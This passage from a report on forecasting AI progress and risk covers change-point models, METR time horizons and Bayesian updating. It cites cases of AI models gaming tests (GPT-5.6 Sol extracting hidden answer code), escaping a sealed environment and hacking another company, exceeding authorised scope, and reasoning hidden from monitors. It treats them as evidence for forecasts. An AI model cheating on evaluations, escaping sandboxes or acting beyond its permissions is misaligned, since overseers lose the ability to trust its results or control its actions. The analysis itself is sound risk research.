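A developer doesn't know the two trends in advance, or the date on which one might have replaced the other, but a change-point model can estimate them from the data. Epoch AI applied one to its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Its analysts took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, they fitted two straight lines that met on that date. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it.

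Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so the analysts penalised the two-line model for its extra parameters. After the penalty, the data favoured a break by a factor of 5.7. This Bayes factor works like a likelihood ratio, except that it compares models whose parameters are unknown. It would raise a 10% prior to 39% and a 50% prior to 85%. This is modest evidence for a near doubling in speed, and the factor may still be too high because successive records are not independent observations. When the analysts resampled the data, 90% of the estimated break dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the estimated speed-ups were between 1.3 and 3.1 times.

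The analysis did not test a smooth exponential curve, and Epoch AI acknowledges elsewhere that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, because after a single break, next year's gain should be about the same as this year's, but if acceleration continues, it should be larger.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added an observation and repeated the process. This is a good test for forecasting because a curve that follows the noise will predict badly. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering,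 and another to other models. The reasoning models had a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data aren't enough to determine how fast progress will be later.

The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

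A break is much harder to see as it happens. According to later figures from Epoch AI, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. When OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, that trend predicted a score of about 132.6, and the top of the 90% prediction interval was 137.7. The model scored 136.6, so it would not have counted as a jump. Its successor o1 scored 142.7 in December, more than 3 points above the top of the interval for that month. The evidence therefore took three months to become clear. An analyst at the time would also have had a less certain trend line, because Epoch fitted this one partly to later models.

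Reasoning models have since raised the record by 14 points a year, and the developer should judge new results against this faster trend. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with an interval from 166 to 176. A record of 175 on that date would be impressive, but it would not be a jump because it falls within the interval.

A general index can also fail to show a jump in a narrower skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on the general index in July 2026, 2 points below the trend line, but it was far above the trend on Epoch's index of software exploits. A developer worried about hacking therefore needs to track the trend in that skill separately.

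### Changes in tasks, tools and scoring

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, the trend became steeper. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The ratio between GPT-5's horizon and that of the second GPT-4 version grew 3.6-fold, or nearly two doublings, though neither model had changed. The new estimates may well be better, but they are evidence that progress had been faster all along, not that it had just sped up. A developer that adopts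 a new test should recalculate the whole series before looking for a break in the trend.

Scoring decisions can matter even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

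| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the three figures robust and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A result this ambiguous is about as likely with a jump as without one, so it should hardly change the forecast.

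Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible best guess, but it can't serve as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

Even a usable measurement may not distinguish between two trends. In 2025, METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on-trend and estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range covers 2.2 doublings, or almost nine months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The result was compatible with both steady progress and a moderate acceleration.

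ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The harness made more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to none.

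Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which it says TNW had also published. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history, without changing the model, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

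| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large, and ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". So capability on this kind of task probably did jump, but by less than headlines suggested.

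A better harness increases what the whole system can do, and a developer that forecasts harm should account for this. But Sol could already benefit from those settings in July, so the gain from them was not new in September. A developer can separate the effect of the harness from that of the model by running the old and new models in both set-ups. It should use the same set-up throughout when estimating a trend, and the strongest available one when estimating what a malicious user could do with a model.

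The scale is also a problem. The essay *General capability* argues that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. It compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. If scores on such an index rise twice as fast, that therefore doesn't mean the danger is growing twice as fast. A developer can partly avoid this problem by also forecasting specific abilities, such as finding an unknown software flaw without help.

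### When an incident is evidence about capability

An incident can reveal an ability that the tests missed. In July, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape from a sealed environment. How much a developer should learn from this depends on what it already believed. Suppose such an escape is ten times as likely if models can find these flaws unaided as if they can't. A developer that had given this ability a 20% probability should raise it to 71%. One that had already given it 95% should go to 99.5%, which would hardly affect its plans.

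An ability can also appear suddenly because the developer ran far more agents, even if the model is no better than the last one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each agent independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of seeing at least one escape would be only 1% in a test with 100 agents, but 86% with 20,000.

A lack of incidents is poor evidence that capability has stalled. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If this result holds up outside OpenAI's own test, the more capable model will cause fewer incidents of this kind, and a forecaster who inferred capability from the number of incidents would wrongly conclude that AI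 had become weaker.

### How published forecasts moved

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who later investigated the July attack, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps with time horizons of eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was about 2.3 hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate but had not involved any very large jumps, and their absence is also evidence about how likely such jumps are.

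The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved the other way in 2026. In April, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, changed his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. The group had switched to METR's new tasks, added results for new models and adopted a shorter doubling time, partly because the new tasks showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Because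 the group published its reasons separately, readers can see that only part of the revision came from new models continuing a fast trend.

By August, the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

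The largest revision followed an investigation by METR inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

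That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). A slow baseline would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration.

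The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A developer repeating this exercise should date all its models the same way. If it dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the recent gaps between models will look too short and progress too fast.

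Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

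In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that many forecasters who changed their estimates after the report were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before. Someone who had already accepted that figure should have revised their forecast only a little in November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so he had reason to revise more. Thezvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

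Outsiders also had less evidence than METR, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". An outside forecaster has to treat METR's conclusion as the judgement of well-informed people who may have misread the data. Anthropic's own forecasters can examine the data directly, so they have less excuse for relying on the headline figure.

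A faster trend doesn't by itself mean a catastrophe is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, although it says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Forecasts of a narrower ability were further off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly exhausted their tasks, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes they had forecast for 2028. If a developer monitors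 a model's written reasoning, this jump could matter more than a higher score on a general index, because the model can do more work that doesn't appear in that reasoning.

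## How far should one piece of news move a forecast?

After choosing a likelihood ratio for a new report, a developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the report should change the forecast. Few people can do the arithmetic in their heads, and some of the results are surprising.

| Prior | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
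| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 34% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 14% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% | 93% |

A likelihood ratio of 50 raises a 0.1% forecast to just under 5% and a 20% forecast to 93%. Two employees can therefore read the same incident report, agree completely on how strong the evidence is, and end up further apart in percentage points than before.

Strong evidence can justify a large revision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a supposedly sealed test environment has an open route to the internet. An engineer then loads an outside web page from inside it. If this result is 1,000 times as likely when the route exists as when it doesn't, the developer should raise the probability to 91%, and it would be a mistake to move only to 3% out of caution.

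Most news is much weaker than this. A developer can check quickly by estimating how likely the news would be if the hypothesis were false. The probability of the news if the hypothesis is true can't be more than 100%, so an estimate of 20% limits the ratio to 5, which would take a 1% forecast to 4.8% at most. In August 2026, when developers were searching their old logs, another disclosure of an old incident might have had a 50% chance if the risk had not risen. Even an alarming disclosure would then have a ratio of at most 2.

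### One event, many articles

Suppose an incident report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a forecast from 1% to 2.9%. Five newspapers then cover the report. A forecaster who treats each article as new evidence multiplies the original odds by 3 five times, or by 243, and arrives at 71%.

The ratio for each article should depend on what the forecaster already knows. Once a break-in is public, newspapers will write about it whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the ratio for another article is close to 1. An article that contains a new fact should count only for that fact. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the outside investigators added important facts about how the agents had worked together, but the OECD's second database entry added none.

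Whether two observations overlap as evidence also depends on the forecast. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each saw Claude Mythos 5 act against real targets, in different test environments. These observations are largely separate evidence for a forecast about Mythos 5, but the second adds much less to a forecast about other developers' models because it concerns the same model as the first.

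People also make the opposite mistake. Piccione and Rubinstein argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to recognise how strong two weak signals of a rare event are when combined. Suppose two independent audits each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Either alone would raise a 1% forecast to 9.2%, so someone might look at both and settle on about 9%. But because the audits are independent, their ratios multiply to 100, and the correct forecast is 50%. A developer therefore has to find out where each report got its information before combining them.

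### What a quiet quarter should do to a forecast

A present forecast must equal the average of the possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. Forecasters often call this conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a catastrophe by some fixed date at 5%. It would raise this to 15% if a serious incident happened this quarter, and it thinks that such an incident has a 20% chance. If there is no incident, the new forecast x must satisfy

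5% = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × x

which gives x = 2.5%. Counting cases leads to the same answer. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 contain a catastrophe. An incident happens this quarter in 200 of the futures, and 30 of those also contain a catastrophe. The other 20 catastrophes are spread over 800 quiet futures, which is 2.5%.

Many people would raise the forecast from 5% to 15% after an incident but leave it at 5% after a quiet quarter. If the chance of an incident is 20%, the average of their future forecasts is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5%, or 7%, which is higher than their current forecast even though they haven't learned anything yet. They should either raise the forecast to 7% now or lower it below 5% after a quiet quarter.

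The forecast should fall gradually. If the incident rate is constant through the quarter, the forecast should be about 3.8% after six and a half weeks without an incident and 2.5% at the end. A well-run forecast of a rare disaster will therefore often drift down in small steps and occasionally jump up.

The same equation limits how far the forecast can jump. If the current forecast is 5% and the chance of an incident is 20%, an incident can't raise the forecast above 25%, because 0.2 × 25% already accounts for the whole 5%. A developer that says an incident would raise its forecast to 40% must currently believe that the risk is at least 0.2 × 40%, or 8%.

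How far a quiet quarter should lower the forecast depends on how well the developer detects incidents. If it would detect only half of them, whatever their severity, the chance of detecting one this quarter is 10% rather than 20%, and a quarter with no detected incidents should lower the forecast only to 3.9%. The forecast must also keep the same end date. A forecast for "the next twelve months" covers a different period each time it is made, so it can stay at 5% through many quiet quarters without inconsistency.

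### Testing whether forecasts move too much

Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for most news about AI, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular revision was too large. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test a series of revisions without knowing the ratios. They define two quantities for a forecast p that changes over time:

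movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0 or 100%. If people follow Bayes' rule and start with the right prior, their expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. They can change their minds a lot, but on average they must become correspondingly more certain.

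The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Conservation of expected evidence requires q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The developer in the quarterly example meets this requirement. Its expected movement is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.025², or 0.0025, which equals the expected fall in its uncertainty over the quarter, from 0.0475 to 0.045.

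If a forecast swings from 5% to 15% and back twice, each of the four moves adds 0.1², for a total movement of 0.04. The forecast ends where it began, so uncertainty has not fallen. A 5% forecast has an expected total movement of 0.0475 by the time the outcome is known, and the four swings add up to 84% of that.

This is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster was irrational, because the equality holds only on average and individual cases vary enormously. If no news arrives before the outcome is known, a 5% forecast has a movement of 0.0025 when the event fails to happen and 0.9025 when it does. Since movement can't be negative, it can exceed 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. For a 5% forecast, that limit is 0.95, so a developer would have to see a single forecast make 95 swings of ten points before it could reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that the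 forecaster was rational. This limit is very cautious. For a 50% forecast, the same method gives 5, while Augenblick and Rabin believe from numerical work that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Too little movement is even harder to prove from one forecast, because a rational forecast of a rare event can drift down in tiny steps.

The practical test therefore pools many forecasts and checks whether the average difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is close to zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3. Forecasts near 50% have an expected movement of 0.25 each, so about 12 would be enough once they are settled. At 5%, about 63 would be needed. The forecasts should also be reasonably independent, which they would not be if they all jumped because of the Hugging Face attack.

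Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' movement was 20% greater than the fall in their uncertainty. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit that a developer could measure and point out. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction in sports prices were close to equal after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. So prices in a liquid market seem to move by roughly the right amount, and a developer without such a market should expect its staff to move their forecasts too much.

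Ordinary people can do far worse than tournament forecasters. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that, in a nationally representative survey of expected earnings, average movement was 5.18 times the reduction in uncertainty. The paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this.

Excess movement usually points to over-reaction or neglect of the base rate, and too little movement points to under-reaction or confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing view. But a forecaster who ignored all news until the outcome was known would still pass the test if the starting probabilities were calibrated. The test also can't assess revisions to an expected number or date unless the forecaster states how uncertain the estimate is. Someone whose expected date for an automated coder repeatedly shifts by two years might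 be rational if the range of possible dates is wide. A developer that wants to use the test should therefore record probabilities of events, such as the arrival of an automated coder by the end of 2028.

### Too much from weak news, too little from strong news

Telling people to react less in general would be a poor remedy, because they make errors in both directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people consistently over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones. They start from the idea that people know which way the evidence points but not exactly how far to move, which would lead them to treat weak and strong evidence too much alike. They tested this in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. The correct answer is known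 in the abstract experiments, which makes errors easier to measure, and the market data come from people with money at stake.

Suppose an employee perceives a ratio of 1.2 as 2, and a ratio of 50 as 12. (These numbers are invented.) The weak news should raise a 5% forecast to 5.9%, but the employee raises it to 9.5%. The strong news should raise the same 5% forecast to 72%, but the employee raises it only to 39%. Errors on weak news accumulate. Ten independent items with a ratio of 1.2 should raise 5% to 25%, but someone who perceives each ratio as 2 ends up at 98%. Staff at an AI developer are at real risk of this because they often see weak signals, such as an odd transcript or a slightly better test score. When something like the July attack then happens, the same people may raise their forecasts too little.

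Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, summarise two other bodies of research that reached different results. In surveys of economic and financial forecasts, people mostly over-react, especially over long horizons. In experiments where people infer which of several possible states is true, they mostly under-react, especially to strong signals. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes an explanation based on limited attention, in which people start from how informative signals usually are in their experience and adjust only partly for the features of the particular signal. Neglecting one feature produces the usual pattern of over-reaction to weak signals and under-reaction to strong ones, but that pattern may not hold when people neglect several at once.

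Developers may over-react to a serious incident because catastrophe forecasts have long horizons, or under-react because the incident is strong evidence. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger for forecasts of AI catastrophes. A uniform correction, such as halving every revision, would reduce over-reaction but worsen under-reaction. Having staff write down the two probabilities behind each likelihood ratio is better because it forces them to judge how strong the evidence is.

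### Do good forecasters move in small steps?

The largest body of evidence on how successful forecasters revise comes from a four-year tournament with over 400,000 probability forecasts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) measured how often forecasters changed their forecasts, how large the changes were, and how often they confirmed an earlier forecast instead. Accurate forecasters tended to make small, frequent changes. Small changes were already a sign of accuracy early on, and forecasters who tended to change their forecasts rather than confirm them improved more over time. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also lists frequent revision among the main predictors of accuracy in a forecasting tournament, alongside cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and time spent thinking.

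This is a correlation, and the small steps may not cause the accuracy. Someone who starts with a good forecast has less to correct later, so accuracy could cause the small steps. Diligent people may also read more news, which would both improve their forecasts and give them more occasions to revise them. A developer that ordered its staff to change every forecast by one point a week would not make them better forecasters.

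Scientific American describes an experiment that partly answers this objection. The researchers gave an hour of training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random. The trained group then revised their forecasts in smaller, more frequent steps and became more accurate than the control group. Because the assignment was random, differences in diligence can't explain the result. But the training could have improved accuracy in some other way, with smaller steps as a by-product, so the experiment is more direct evidence for training than for small steps.

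The finding is compatible with large revisions after strong evidence. Small revisions are right when news arrives gradually, and a forecaster who follows a story closely will have taken in much of the evidence before the headline appears. But news about AI incidents often arrives all at once. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's role in the July attack when the company disclosed it, although some of its staff had seen warning signs since May. An outsider could reasonably make one large revision, but a forecaster inside OpenAI with access to the alerts should have made several smaller ones earlier. A developer should therefore ask for frequent reviews and base the size of each revision on the evidence.

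### Fixing the ratios before anything happens

Once something has happened, it is hard to judge honestly how likely it would have been if the hypothesis were false. After an escape, some people will say it was bound to happen and others that nobody could have foreseen it. A company also has an incentive to favor whichever answer lets it continue. It can avoid much of this bias by agreeing in advance how far a specified event would move the forecast.

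The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for estimating how far one piece of news should move a forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world population falling below 5,000. Each interviewee then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. After a rough screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts gave more careful answers on a shorter list, although each expert saw only some of it.

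For each question, respondents gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The survey software used the limit described above to check whether these answers were consistent with the respondent's overall forecast, and asked for a revision if they were not.

One question was whether, by 2050, developers would have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as gathering resources or hacking. If this happened, the superforecasters would multiply their probability of extinction by 2.4 on average, and the experts by 1.4. If it never happened, the experts would multiply theirs by 0.6. The experts gave the event a 54% chance, so the weighted average of their multipliers is 0.54 × 1.4 + 0.46 × 0.6, or 1.03. Conservation of expected evidence requires this average to be 1, so the experts as a group were close to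 consistent.

Even careful wording leaves room for argument. The agents in the July attack hacked another company, but it is debatable whether stopping a group of agents amounts to disabling the AI system they ran on. A developer should agree in advance on who will settle such disputes.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by value of information, which combines how likely an event is with how much it would change the forecast. An event that would change the forecast greatly but will almost certainly never happen scores low. The measure can be expressed as the share of the uncertainty about extinction that a question is expected to resolve. Among the superforecasters, the best question, about AI causing more than a million unintended deaths with an ineffective response, was expected to resolve only 6.3%. The best among the experts was expected to resolve 14.7%. Even well-chosen questions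 therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place, but those about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites.

The averages conceal large disagreements. If AI systems were keeping many people from their money, their votes or the internet by 2030, the superforecasters would multiply their probability of extinction by 13 on average. Nearly all of this increase comes from one forecaster, who would go from 0.1% to 10%, while the others would on average not change their forecasts. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance. These answers are coherent, but they imply that half of the forecaster's 0.1% comes from cases where the event happens. If it doesn't happen by 2030, which the forecaster considers 99.5% likely, the forecast must fall by half, to about 0.05%.

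Averages can be incoherent even when every individual is coherent. On average, the superforecasters gave the million-deaths scenario a 6% chance and a multiplier of 23. If a single person's answers are coherent, the product of those two numbers can't exceed 1, but the product of the averages is about 1.4. A developer should therefore keep each person's answers together and check them for coherence before combining them with other people's.

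A developer also can't multiply the answers to separate questions. The superforecasters' multipliers for four of the worst events were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4, whose product is over 1,400. Their multiplier for all four happening together was 10.7. Outliers inflate the product, but the events are also more likely to happen in a world where one of the others does. The developer therefore has to ask about combinations, and four yes-or-no questions have 16 of them, so the list of questions has to be short.

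A developer could write its own list in the form below. The numbers are invented. The starting forecast is 5%, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Event this quarter | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent takes harmful action outside a sealed test | 20% | 15% | 2.5% |
| An audit finds that monitors miss most planted cases | 30% | 9% | 3.3% |
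| A model finds and exploits an unknown software flaw unaided | 10% | 12% | 4.2% |

Anyone who finds the last column too reassuring should change one of the others. In another of the Institute's projects, people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptical group generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would revise its views if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without certain dangerous abilities appearing. A developer can use a list like the one above to hold both groups to what they said.

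### What happened when a threshold was crossed

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert forecast of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That increase multiplies the odds by about 5. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

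By their own figures, the experts should have raised their forecasts to 1.5%, unless they had reason to think the question no longer meant what they had assumed. They may have pictured AI passing the test after years of further progress, when it would also be good at everything else an attacker needs. If a 2025 model could pass, the test was perhaps a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

A later trial gives that reading some support. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2% of those with language models completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median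 predictions of 77 forecasters had been 27% and 12%, respectively. By mid-2025, models' ability to answer virologists' questions had apparently not made novices competent in the lab, though newer models might do better.

Parry and colleagues then checked how forecasters responded, which researchers rarely do. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked what they would forecast if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from language models, they gave a median of 0.7%. Suppose one person started at 0.3%, gave such a result a 25% chance and would move to 0.7% if it happened. Without that result, their forecast should fall to about 0.17%, so the actual fall in the median to 0.2% looks reasonable. But nearly half of the forecasters didn't change their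 forecasts, which is consistent only if they had expected roughly this result or thought the trial had little bearing on outbreaks.

The Institute surveyed this second group after o3 had crossed the threshold, yet its median baseline of 0.3% was the same as the first group's median without that condition. This suggests that forecasters won't automatically adopt their conditional forecasts once the condition is met. It doesn't prove that anyone failed to update as they said they would, because the groups contained different people and the second survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. When a listed event happens, the developer should ask the same people for a new forecast, compare it with their conditional forecast, and have them explain any gap in writing.

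Experts can also make conditional forecasts of how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material was compulsory. A developer can use pairs of forecasts like these to decide in advance which safeguards to adopt after a bad result.

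### When the model behind the forecast is wrong

Bayes' rule guarantees good results only within the set of hypotheses the forecaster has considered. *Divisible Updating*, a theoretical paper on belief revision, notes that Bayesian beliefs are consistent in correctly specified models, meaning that they settle on the truth as evidence accumulates. If the truth lies outside the set, evidence can mislead the forecaster, as with the 20-point gain on a capability index that fitted neither trend.

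A modest chance of error greatly weakens strong evidence. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of producing an alert if a model is dangerous and a 1% chance if it isn't, so the alert is 50 times as likely if the model is dangerous. Now suppose the developer also allows a 5% chance that the monitor is faulty and would produce the alert either way. The probability of an alert becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5% if the model is dangerous and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 6% if it isn't, and the ratio drops to about 9. The alert then raises a 1% forecast to 8% instead of 34%. The developer could recover most of the lost strength by checking whether the monitor was working.

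The same allowance limits how far reassuring news can push a forecast down. Suppose an analysis of a model's safeguards puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%. The developer is 90% confident in the analysis and thinks the risk is 2% if the analysis is wrong. The overall forecast is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.21%. If better safeguards reduced the analysis's figure to 0.001%, the forecast would still be about 0.20%. To go lower, the developer would need evidence that the analysis is sound, such as a review by outsiders who try to break its assumptions.

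Repeated surprises in one direction suggest that the model is wrong. In the quarterly example, the forecast should rise in only one quarter out of five. If the developer's assumptions were right and the chance of an incident stayed the same, three rises in a row would have a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. Three falls in a row would have a probability of 51%, so they would be very weak evidence of a problem. Counting upward and downward revisions is therefore misleading for rare events. The developer should check whether the average change, including its size and direction, is zero.

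Allowing for error can also become an excuse for never changing the forecast. People tend to under-react to strong evidence, and someone who does this and then also allows for possible mistakes discounts the evidence twice. The developer should state the chance of error as a number, include it in the likelihood ratio once, and say what finding would reduce that chance.

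## How should several people's forecasts be combined when nobody trades?

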